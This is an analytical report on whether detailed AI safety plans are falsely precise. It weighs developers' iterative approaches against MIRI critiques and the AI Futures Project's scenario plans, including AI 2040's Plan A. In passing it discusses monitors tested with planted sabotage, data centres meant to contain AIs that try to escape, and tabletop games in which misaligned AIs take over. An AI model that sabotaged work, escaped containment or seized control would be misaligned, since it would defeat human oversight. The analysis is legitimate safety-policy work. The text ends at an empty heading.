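# False precision and adaptive planning in AI safety plans

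## What a safety plan is and what makes uncertainty deep

In AI safety, a plan is a written account of how a developer intends to move from its current systems to far more capable ones without losing control of them. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, which *AI 2040*, a July 2026 policy scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes as AI that is smarter than humans in every way. Critics ask these companies for a plan that covers the whole transition, including the final stage, when the system is more capable than the people checking it. One reply is that nobody knows enough to write such a plan, and that writing one would be false precision, which means stating a claim more exactly than the evidence allows.

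The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, regularly publishes an index in which outside experts grade AI companies. The December 2025 edition, as quoted by The Independent, found that "none has demonstrated a credible plan" for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Existential safety was still the weakest area in the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, thinks the industry has convinced itself that it can work out control "on the fly". The companies reject this criticism. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Pascale Davies (2025), in *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*, that the company's Frontier Safety Framework contains specific protocols for finding and reducing severe risks before they appear. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about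 what kind of document counts as a plan.

The word "superintelligence" is also ambiguous. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies something close to omnipotence and people like himself who do not. At the end of September 2026, President Trump ordered the White House to use "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Nautilus reported in *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, so in White House documents since then the word may mean any AI. This report uses the older, narrower meaning.

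### Four kinds of document

People use "plan" for at least four kinds of document. The examples in the table are invented.

| Document | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan | A sequence of steps towards a stated goal, with dates or conditions, resources and responsible people | "Before we train the next model, Okafor's team of twelve will hide 500 acts of sabotage in the current model's work. If our monitor misses more than five, training waits until the team has rebuilt it." |
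| Safety framework | A developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to evaluations and safeguards | "We test every model for help with making nerve agents. A model that reaches expert level goes only to customers we have vetted." |
| Research roadmap | The problems a developer intends to study, in rough order | "This year we study how to read a model's goals from its internal activity. Next year we try to correct them." |
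| Statement of principles | Aims and values, with no test of whether anyone has met them | "We will build superintelligence responsibly and for the benefit of all." |

These kinds of plan differ in what an outsider can check afterwards. Anyone with access can find out whether Okafor's team ran the test and what happened next. Research often comes to nothing, so a research roadmap can fail without anybody having broken a promise. A company can follow its safety framework fully and still have no idea how it would control a superintelligence, because the framework may cover only the capabilities the company thought to list. A statement of principles gives an outsider nothing to check. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is close to a statement of principles. It is one page long, and critics cited by Nautilus pointed out that it doesn't define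 "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or include a way to measure either.

Two of the most detailed plans come from outside the companies and concern governments. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe applications. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.

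### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

Whether a developer could write a plan of this kind depends on what sort of uncertainty it faces. Roulette is the simple case. A European wheel has 37 pockets, and a one-euro bet on thirteen wins 35 euros if the ball lands there. Nobody knows where the ball will land, but everyone at the table can agree on the chances, and so on the average result: 35 × 1/37 − 1 × 36/37, a loss of about 2.7 cents a bet. Decision theorists write the general rule as

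EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(c(a, s)), summed over all states s,

where a is an action, s is a state the world might turn out to be in, p(s) is the probability of that state, c(a, s) is what happens if one takes the action in that state, and u is how much one values the result. The rational choice is the action with the highest total.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND Corporation study on policy over many decades, gave the usual definition of deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when analysts lack, or decision makers cannot agree on, at least one of the following: a model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, or a way of valuing the outcomes. Without a model, nobody can fill in c(a, s) in the formula. Without agreed probabilities there is no p(s), and people who value outcomes differently have no common u. *Structuring Decisions Under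 Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018), a paper written to interest philosophers in this work, adds that decision makers may not know which actions are open to them now or will be later, in which case the list of a's is also incomplete.

The idea of deep uncertainty goes back to 1921, when Frank Knight separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues took the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a 2001 talk about climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It is now the name of a field, with a standard handbook by Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*.

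Deep uncertainty can arise because experts cannot agree, even if each of them feels sure. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 2 percent, another puts it at 60 percent, and no evidence that both would accept can settle the matter. A company or government that has to act on their advice is then in deep uncertainty.

The speed of progress is one of several parts of the AI problem that fit the definition well. The AI Futures Project expects companies to build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years, while Lee finds the whole scenario implausible. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, treats the speed of progress as one of two open variables. Automated research drives rapid growth in some of its scenarios, while progress levels off in others.

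Another deep uncertainty is whether alignment methods, the techniques for getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, will keep working. Researchers can test a method on today's models but not on a superintelligence, the case that matters most, because none exists. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute doubted two leading approaches, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because "detection is not prevention". Better statistics on present models would not settle that doubt, because there is no agreed account of how the system will behave once it is much more capable.

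CFG's other open variable is whether one developer dominates or several compete. Helgeson explains that standard decision theory works best when outside contingencies do not depend on the choice, as the weather does not depend on whether one carries an umbrella. Competitors, however, respond to what a developer does. If it announces a six-month pause, its rivals may pause too or use the time to overtake it, and the announcement itself affects which they do.

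People also value the outcomes differently. If a single company controlled an obedient superintelligence, its engineers might see that as success, while the AI Futures Project would see it as an unprecedented concentration of power that should be avoided in its own right.

Only parts of the subject are deeply uncertain. A developer can measure how often its monitor catches a known kind of attack, how long an evaluation takes, or how many people it needs to guard a data centre. A plan can give exact figures for these with little risk of overclaiming.

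### Precision and accuracy

Precision is how exact a claim is, and accuracy is how close it comes to the truth. A claim is falsely precise when it is more exact than its evidence supports. Suppose a developer plants 20 acts of sabotage to test a monitor, and the monitor catches 19. One engineer reports a miss rate of 5.00 percent. Her colleague reports a rate between about 0.1 and 25 percent, which is the standard 95 percent confidence interval for one miss in 20. If the true rate is 12 percent, only the colleague's less precise report is accurate. Even if the true rate happens to be 5.00 percent, the first engineer's report is falsely precise, because 20 trials are too few to establish the rate that exactly.

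Even the wide interval depends on the assumption that real sabotage will resemble the planted kind. That may be reasonable for a familiar model. But a much more capable model might do things the testers never thought of, and then the interval is unreliable, however many trials it is based on. This is deep uncertainty rather than ordinary risk, and neither more decimal places nor wider error bars would help.

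Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the experts behind the index, wants companies to prove that they can bring the annual risk of losing control down to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. Instead, he told the index's publishers, the companies admit to risks of one in ten, one in five or even one in three and can neither justify nor improve the numbers, as Davies reported. A company that simply announced Russell's figure would be committing false precision, because no safety record could support it. Using the accident record alone, it would take some 300 million years without an accident to show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk is below one in a hundred million. Reactor engineers reach very small figures by modelling how parts fail and testing the parts. Russell is in effect asking AI companies for a model of this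 kind, which is reasonable even if nobody can supply one yet.

### Planning without an agreed prediction

The obvious way to plan is to predict first and then act. In Helgeson's description of planning for climate change, scientists forecast a region's climate in as much detail as they can, and officials then draw up options to suit the forecast. Lempert and colleagues see two weaknesses in this approach when uncertainty is deep. The work may stop if the parties cannot agree on the forecast. Even if they agree, they are likely to choose a policy fitted closely to a "best guess", which can fail when the guess is wrong.

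Planners can also start with an option and work backwards to the conditions under which it would fail. Helgeson illustrates this with a simplified example based on Boston's water supply. The option is to leave the reservoirs as they are, and the standard is a 95 percent chance of meeting all demand in any given year. The planners find the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which the reservoirs would fall short of that standard. On a chart, these combinations lie on one side of a single line. Climate scientists then only have to judge which side of the line the region is likely to be on, which is much easier to get right than a full forecast.

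An AI developer could do the same. Suppose its safety checks on a new model take four months, so they will fall behind if new models arrive less than four months apart. The developer can work this out without predicting when superintelligence will arrive. People whose predictions differ by twenty years can still agree on that threshold and track the time between models.

The method has drawbacks, as Helgeson makes clear. It groups all failures together, so a city with 94 percent reliability and a city with 40 percent have both failed, though the second is in far worse trouble. In AI, the same group might include both a minor leak and a catastrophe. The line drawn between success and failure for one policy may also be of little use for judging another. Lempert and colleagues went on to develop robust decision making, a more elaborate way of planning without an agreed forecast.

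### Three things "detailed" can mean

A plan can be detailed in its predictions, its actions or its conditions for action. "An AI will be able to do all of our research by June 2028" is a prediction. "On 1 May we move forty engineers to security" is an action. "If an AI does more than half of our research without help, we stop training until outside examiners have tested the monitor" sets a condition for an action.

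The charge of false precision is strongest against the prediction. It applies to the action only to the extent that the action depends on a forecast. If the only reason to move engineers to security is a predicted date, the decision is no more reliable than the date, but better security may be worth having on any timetable. The conditional sentence makes no claim about when an AI will do half of the research, or whether one ever will, so even someone who thinks the future of AI is wholly unpredictable could sincerely write it. It does assume that half is a sensible threshold and that stopping would help. A critic may well dispute both assumptions, but will need a better argument than the unpredictability of the future.

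In much of the dispute over plans, the two sides have different kinds of detail in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their alignment plans, in a post that their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up. They asked for a plan that was "possibly a branching one", to allow for questions the company expected to settle later. They did not expect events to follow the plan, so objections to exact predictions hardly apply to their request. They argued that a plan is useful because it makes a project state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot inconsistencies and notice when new information requires a change.

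*AI 2040* is a harder case because it has detail of every kind. The AI Futures Project recommends that its plan be adopted, predicts the effects that would follow, and gives dates because a concrete scenario needs a timeline. Giving a date as exact as 2029 for an agreement between the US and China is therefore not much of a fault. The predicted effects are more open to the charge of false precision, and the AI Futures Project itself compares forecasting them to working out how best to fight a third world war.

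That leaves three positions on what developers owe the public. Opponents of detailed plans hold that the route to superintelligence is too uncertain for anyone to set out honestly in advance, so developers should work on current problems and respond as evidence arrives. Supporters hold that developers should write out the whole route anyway, because the attempt exposes gaps and hidden assumptions even if the plan later becomes outdated. Those seeking a middle course want an adaptive plan, in which the developer states in advance what it will monitor, which findings will make it change course, and how.

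## The case that a detailed plan would claim more than anyone knows

AI developers have admitted for years that they do not know which safety methods will work. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that ways of finding and fixing safety problems "may be extremely hard to plan out in advance". It said it tended to believe that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless", and it regarded its plans for its next research steps as short-term bets that it would change as it learned more.

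Anthropic did not know how hard it would be to make AI safe. Existing techniques might already be close to sufficient. Catastrophe might be a real danger that a large scientific effort could prevent. Or it might be impossible to control a system much more intelligent than people, in which case nobody should build one and the main task would be persuading the world to stop. Because each possibility requires a different plan, Anthropic spread its research over several methods.

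OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives a different reason. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump, but it now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. A developer can only rehearse for a jump, whereas continuous progress lets it learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one. OpenAI therefore prefers small steps to "working backward from hypothetical end states", and it adds that "we don't even have all the questions".

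OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports an example. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". A plan written a year earlier might well have missed the same failures. But OpenAI could learn from them only because it could pause and repair the model. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, in which case small steps would lead developers to the wrong conclusion.

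Neither company argues that a detailed plan would be dishonest, so the argument has to be reconstructed from what they do say. Nobody has a superintelligence to test safety methods on, so a plan that lists the methods in order, with dates, is largely guesswork. Readers may mistake the detail for knowledge, and researchers have tested whether they do. Regulators would then worry less than they should, and staff might stick to the plan after it had stopped making sense. So an honest developer publishes its principles and next steps, and leaves the rest of the plan unspecified.

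This is a good argument against choosing the methods now, but not against promising to stop if a certain test fails. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would make commitments of this kind.

### The arithmetic of long plans

A long plan can be a poor bet even if every step in it is a good one. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, and the result of one has no effect on the others. The chance that all ten succeed is

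0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A plan with ten independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of working, will fail about two times in three, even though each step will probably work. Small changes in the figure for each step greatly change the plan's chance of success. At 80 percent a step it drops to 11 percent, and at 99 percent it rises to 90. Nobody can say which figure is right for a step that involves a superintelligence, so nobody can say whether the plan is very likely to fail or very likely to succeed.

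This calculation assumes that a single failure ruins the whole plan. Suppose instead that each step has a fallback that rescues half of the failures. Each step then succeeds 95 percent of the time, and the whole plan's chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent. The fallback has to be different enough from the original method to work where that method fails. If both have the same weakness and the fallback rescues only a tenth of the failures, the plan's chance of success is 39 percent.

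The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose all ten rely on the assumption that the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning it uses, and all ten fail if that assumption is false. If the assumption has a 5 percent chance of being false, each step must succeed about 94.7 percent of the time when the assumption is true to keep its overall chance of success at 90 percent. The chance that the whole plan works is then 0.95 × 0.947¹⁰, or about 55 percent.

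| Ten steps, each 90 percent likely to succeed before any fallback | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| Independent, no fallbacks | 35% |
| Independent, fallbacks rescue a tenth of failures | 39% |
| Independent, fallbacks rescue half of failures | 60% |
| One shared assumption causes half of each step's failures, no fallbacks | 55% |
| The same, with fallbacks that rescue half of the other failures | 73% |

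Correlated failures improve the odds because they tend to happen together, which leaves more cases in which nothing goes wrong. But they also create a one-in-twenty chance that everything fails at once, and adding more fallbacks of the same kind will not reduce that chance.

Correlation is far more damaging when safeguards are meant to back each other up. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers that would all have to fail for an accident to happen. If three layers each miss 10 percent of attacks independently, one attack in a thousand gets through. If half of each layer's misses come from a shared blind spot, about one in twenty gets through, which is fifty times as many.

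The arithmetic is a strong reason not to rely on a plan with a single track, but a weak reason to have no plan, since a fallback that nobody has prepared is unlikely to rescue half of the failures. A critic can also misuse the arithmetic by dividing any plan into more and more steps and giving each the same 90 percent chance of success. A late step should be given its chance of success assuming the earlier steps worked, which is often higher. A company with only a one-page statement of principles still has to get through all ten steps, even if it doesn't list them.

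### Plans that reassure without protecting

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody knew how to manage. He called them "fantasy documents". They resemble working plans, with equipment lists and chains of command, but their main effect is to convince the public that experts have the danger under control.

One of his cases is oil transport in Alaska. Alyeska, a company owned by a group of oil firms, ran the terminal at Valdez and was responsible for the first response to spills. Its 1987 plan included a scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill because state regulators insisted on one. Alyeska called such a spill highly unlikely and promised to have equipment at the scene of an accident within five hours. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef and spilled roughly 260,000 barrels. Alyeska's barge was awaiting repair with its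 equipment unloaded, and it took more than twelve hours to arrive.

Clarke also argued that the barge would not have saved the coast even if it had arrived on time, because nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from an open-water spill of that size. The planners had extrapolated from what crews could do with small spills. Clarke called this an "apparent affinity", a claim that an unfamiliar problem is like one experts have already handled. He found the same reasoning among officials who planned for nuclear war as if it were a very large natural disaster.

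An AI company would do the same if it based a detailed plan for controlling superintelligence on scaling up what works on present models. But OpenAI's less detailed policy of learning from the current system also assumes that the next one will be similar enough for the lessons to carry over. Clarke chose his cases because they were striking, so they show that plans can mislead people but not how often they do.

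A detailed document can also fail even when engineers understand the danger. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed it the year before.

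The Nimrod Review, published in 2009 after the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after some thirty years of flying and had treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident. He wanted safety cases to be shorter and clearer, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of trying to prove its absence.

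Opponents of detailed plans can fairly cite the Nimrod aircraft as proof that people may produce a long safety document without making anything safer. But Haddon-Cave blamed carelessness, and the engineers could have climbed into the aircraft and seen the hot pipe next to the fuel system. Nobody can inspect a superintelligence in advance, so even a careful author of a plan for one might miss a comparable hazard.

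### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent within three years. It is a forecast, not a safety plan, but any plan with dates needs a forecast. The project supported the story with a mathematical model, which a physicist who writes as titotal criticized in detail two months later.

The model estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding work thirty times as fast and as cheaply as a person. It relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, of the length of task that an AI can complete. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and the model used tasks that the AI completes 80 percent of the time. In early 2025 that length was about 15 minutes. In one version of the model it doubled after 4.5 months, and each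 later doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. The time needed for all the doublings together is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

After 45 months, the curve reaches tasks of infinite length. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) pointed out that an AI starting with tasks of a nanosecond would reach infinite length on the same day. The forecasters used the curve only up to a threshold, so their results included no infinitely long tasks. Still, they gave this version about 40 percent of the weight, and titotal thought they had hardly any evidence for its shape.

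The charge of false precision arose because the model fixed the starting length at exactly 15 minutes and the speed-up at exactly 10 percent, although the speed-up was one of its most influential inputs. The model drew most of its inputs at random from a range, which made its spread of dates look like a fair picture of the uncertainty, but the fixed values left much of the real uncertainty out. A graph that the project had shared widely turned out not to come from the model.

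titotal fitted two curves to METR's eleven measurements to show how little could be concluded from the data. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one reached tasks of infinite length and the other only tasks that take a few months. Of six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, five put the arrival of the superhuman coder between 2026 and the mid-2030s, and one never reached that level.

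Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied for himself and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, agreed that the graph did not represent the model well, and withdrew one of their arguments for accelerating growth. Lifland had already prepared a new version in which the 10 percent could vary. But the two stood by their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They thought it better to publish the least bad model available, where others could correct it, than to keep their reasoning private. Another commentary, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the criticism but found that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

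The AI Futures Project then replaced the model. With typical settings, the accelerating version of the old model had put the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model, which the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, put it in December 2031. About two years of that five-year difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before then. The old model had a bug in that part and did not properly account for diminishing returns. titotal had questioned the same part in June, and Lifland had replied that he and Kokotajlo had not had time to study the criticism in depth.

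The project says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did, which gives opponents of detailed plans a strong example. A company that had scheduled its safety work around January 2027 would have relied on a date that moved by almost five years, mostly because the forecasters found faults in their own calculation.

The forecast did better against events than this history suggests. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 or 84 percent. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted, while the best score on a well-known programming test was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85. The length of tasks AI could complete grew almost exactly as fast as a typical run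 of the old model implied, but at only two thirds of the pace on the faulty graph. Anyone who judged the forecast by the graph would have thought it was failing where the model was nearly right. The forecasters graded their own work, and the grades cover only the first year.

The episode is a strong reason not to build a plan around exact dates, but it doesn't support making plans vague. titotal didn't recommend vagueness either, and ended the critique by advising people to look for plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty".

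### Vague plans convey confidence too

Critics have focused on the fact that a developer that declines to write a detailed plan usually keeps building. In MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, an author writing in a personal capacity accuses OpenAI of treating uncertainty as a "Get Out Of Jail Free card". The essay quotes a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement, both of which stressed how much scientists did not yet know. The author argues that if superintelligence might kill everyone, ignorance is a reason to wait.

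The author also sees a double standard. OpenAI passes over well-known arguments that things could go badly, yet it relies on the hope that more intelligent AI will help to align superintelligence, which it admits is "not yet proven". This hope is in effect an unwritten plan. Fortune (2025) reported a related complaint from Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, who thought the company was leaning towards releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right, going step by step means taking the next step by default.

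Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who also write for MIRI under their own names, make a similar case against safety frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They read the frameworks of five developers, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and inserted the words they thought were missing. For example, they put "we believe" in front of Anthropic's claim that a set of safeguards was "appropriate for all of our current models". The change matters because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

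The best example from Collman and colleagues concerns persuasion. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood the danger well enough, yet the same policy required a "compelling case" that no threat outside the company's evaluations carried a substantial risk. As Collman and colleagues point out, poor understanding of a danger is not evidence that it is small. Their criticisms of wording apply to earlier versions of these documents, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks later in 2025 and Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026.

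They want each developer to publish numbers: the chance that it fails to foresee a dangerous ability, the chance that it misses one in testing, the chance that its safeguards fail, and the risk it is willing to accept. These numbers can be guesses, provided the developer revises them as it learns. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked at eight AI companies and found no public safety plan with numerical limits on the risk of losing control.

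This may look like a demand for false precision, but a developer could answer "between 1 and 30 percent, and our own staff disagree". Opponents can reply that under deep uncertainty even the range is invented. But a company that keeps building has already acted on some view of the risk. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, B the value of success and L the loss in a catastrophe, and count stopping as zero. Building is then worthwhile on average only if

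(1 − p) × B > p × L, which means p < B / (B + L).

A company that thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good can justify building only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 percent. If it calls the risk unknowable and builds anyway, it is acting as if it knew the chance was below that.

A developer can reply that stopping is not worth zero if its rivals carry on, because the catastrophe may then happen anyway, perhaps caused by someone less careful. On this view, the developer should consider how much its own work raises or lowers the risk. Anthropic has long reasoned this way, and argues that safety research needs access to the most advanced models. But this only replaces one bet with another, about what competitors would do and how much good the research does. Collman and colleagues knew of no published estimate in which Anthropic had weighed the risk it creates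 against the risk it removes.

The reply therefore refutes the idea that saying little is the modest choice. It does not show that anyone could write out the whole route to a safe superintelligence, and Collman and colleagues do not expect the companies' engineers to manage it. They must also justify their own confident claim that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence, a system nobody has seen. Halting development would take many steps, including agreement between rival companies and governments, and the arithmetic of long plans applies to those steps too.

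A developer can at least write down the assumptions it is relying on and the findings that would make it abandon them. OpenAI comes close when it says that evidence from more capable models "could cause us to update our approach" of using AI to align superintelligence, but it does not say what evidence would do so.

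## The case that writing out the details exposes weak plans

Most people who ask for a detailed plan do not expect events to follow it. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, from July 2026, Luisa Rodriguez asked Daniel Kokotajlo why anyone needs a written plan for superintelligence, given that past arms control agreements took decades and grew out of one crisis after another. Kokotajlo answered that people will probably muddle through, but that their chances depend on how many possibilities they have thought about first. He quoted the saying that Anthropic had used in 2023, that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project took it as a reason to spend most of a year writing a full plan. They think a weak proposal can seem workable for a long time if it is described only in general terms, and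 that its flaws can become clear when somebody tries to describe it year by year.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) explains how to test a proposal by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. People sometimes act against their interests, through ignorance or because they cannot coordinate, but then the writer has to explain why. A proposal is in trouble if nobody can write a story in which it solves the hard problems.

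The AI Futures Project expects the exercise to expose six kinds of fault.

| Fault | Proposal | What the writer runs into |
|---|---|---|
| Applause light, a phrase that appeals to values nobody disputes | Democratic, multinational development of advanced AI | There may be nothing to write beyond "democracy is good" |
| Bad analogy | Retrain displaced workers, as in earlier waves of automation | The AI can also do the jobs that people retrain for |
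| Unexamined consequences | Beat China to human-level AI | Nobody has decided what to do with a one-year lead |
| Unfollowed incentives | An international safety agreement | Countries that wanted to race will look for a way out |
| Inconsistency | A pause agreed between the US and China | Neither side has a good way to check on the other |
| Missing the main problem | Make developers pay for the harm their AI causes | The law does not affect the decision that matters most |

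*AI 2027* illustrates the last fault. In its story, the leading American company uses an AI called Agent-4 to do research 50 times as fast, without knowing whether it is aligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The company must either keep using Agent-4 and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and lose its lead. A liability law might have stopped some risky products earlier, but it does little to settle this choice. The AI Futures Project accepts that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could reasonably reject the whole story, and that a modest measure may be worth having even if it doesn't change the ending. In that case, the writer should look for a story in which the measure does matter, and note how far that story departs from what they would normally expect.

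The inconsistency about checking comes from the project's own work. The team wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing this, they realized that a firm agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying what happens in the other country's data centres, and that much of this technology did not exist. So they added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it, and this became one of their policy priorities. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped to catch this kind of mistake when they asked developers to put their assumptions in one place.

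This is only one anecdote, and it comes from people who recommend the method. Kokotajlo has since qualified it. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he said that inspectors could enforce a pause today by visiting data centres and checking that the chips were cold. But the chips would then be serving no customers. So without the missing technology, a pause would be expensive but possible, and the team may have learned more about its cost than its feasibility.

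### What the method costs

The AI Futures Project concedes that a story is a poor way to show uncertainty. A story has to follow one path, so it can't easily include a line like "then, with 38 percent probability, the government takes over the AI companies". Readers can't tell which details the argument depends on and may argue over trivial ones. The project's remedy is to put the probabilities and reasoning in footnotes and supplements. A story also takes longer to read than a list of principles, so busy officials should get the list too.

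Writers may also grow more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped, a problem outside reviewers can help with. The project's main concern is that people will fix on a single scenario, which can be unlikely even if it is the author's best guess. Imagining events in detail also tends to make them seem more probable. The project therefore recommends writing many scenarios with different starting points and choosing policies that would work in most of them.

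That last remedy is hard to carry out. *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, complains that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much depth, and asks others to try. Until they do, an official who wants a full scenario has only one to read, which is when people fixate on it.

One weakness of the equilibrium test is that it leaves out events in which people don't follow their incentives. One reader of the original essay pointed out that leaders often act on pride or whim. If Xi Jinping insulted President Trump on television, the reader argued, American policy would change a great deal while American interests stayed the same.

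### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The fullest test of the method so far is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, from the 2030 arrival it projects without government action. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that one of Kokotajlo's reasons for releasing it was to set a minimum standard for other proposals. By that standard, anyone who offers a different AI policy should be able to say where it leads and whether that outcome is at least as good.

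In the story, AI becomes the biggest issue of the 2028 US election. In 2029 the new president makes a deal with China, and the two governments stop new training runs for about six months. Engineers modify existing data centres to serve customers but not train large models, and builders start on new ones that both sides can inspect. Training then resumes below a ceiling that the two countries raise together. When AIs reach the level of the best human experts, the governments pause again. They keep these AIs in data centres designed to hold them even if they want to escape, and set vast numbers of them to work on alignment. People go further only when they are very sure of the results.

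Two features are supposed to hold the deal together. Companies publish how they train their models, so outsiders can spot dangerous work. Each country can also destroy the other's newer data centres, which either have remote switches or are in a third country. If the deal collapses, both sides should end up roughly where they started.

The year 2040 follows from assumptions that a critic can examine, though it may look falsely precise. Alexander gives several reasons for a delay of a decade or two instead of fifty years. Arms control agreements tend to lapse, as New START did in 2026. A country could hide some chips, and the authors estimate that a secret project using them would take more than a decade to become decisive. Better hardware and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous systems. Someone who thinks the deal could last for a century, or that secret projects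 would move faster, can see which assumption to change and whether the date would become earlier or later.

Kokotajlo has said he might favour a full shutdown, called Plan S, if he became convinced that governments could keep a deal stable for decades. He would want something faster than Plan A if the two countries could not trust each other for ten years. Short companion scenarios cover Plan S and three other courses: sabotaging Chinese AI projects, using America's lead for modest safety measures, and simply racing. Within Plan A, the second pause can continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. Another branch follows what Kokotajlo considers the most likely failure, in which regulators approve an AI that they wrongly believe to be safe. However, his conditions for changing plans have no thresholds, so two people could agree with all of them and still disagree about whether it was time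 to switch.

The authors put the chance of governments carrying out something like the plan at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo cites a 15 percent chance of catastrophe even if they do. *Additional research for Plan A* names US domestic governance as an area of particular doubt, partly because it is outside the team's expertise. The team also disagreed about secret projects and is very uncertain about the economics.

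An estimate can lose its stated uncertainty when it is retold. A supplement on secret projects, which a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without the US getting clear evidence of it. Alexander's introduction gives a single number, 1.5 percent, for what seems to be much the same quantity.

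Within weeks of publication, Kokotajlo changed his mind about the order of events. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, because China will take the offer more seriously and because waiting is dangerous. He estimates an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. In the scenario, the deal starts in 2029, a year before full automation. So by his estimate, there is about an even chance that the deal would start too late to prevent the automation it is meant to prevent. Opponents of detailed plans could rightly call this a serious flaw, but anyone can find it by comparing the two dates.

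The project has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with the US and China already informally agreed on something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but some still ended badly. In one, the players restricted computing power without opening up the research, and made little progress on alignment for several years. Then a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something similar happened roughly twice. Because these games began with the hardest political step already taken, they can't show that anyone would take it. They are more useful for finding out how the plan might fail afterwards.

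### Is the plan wrong, or too exact?

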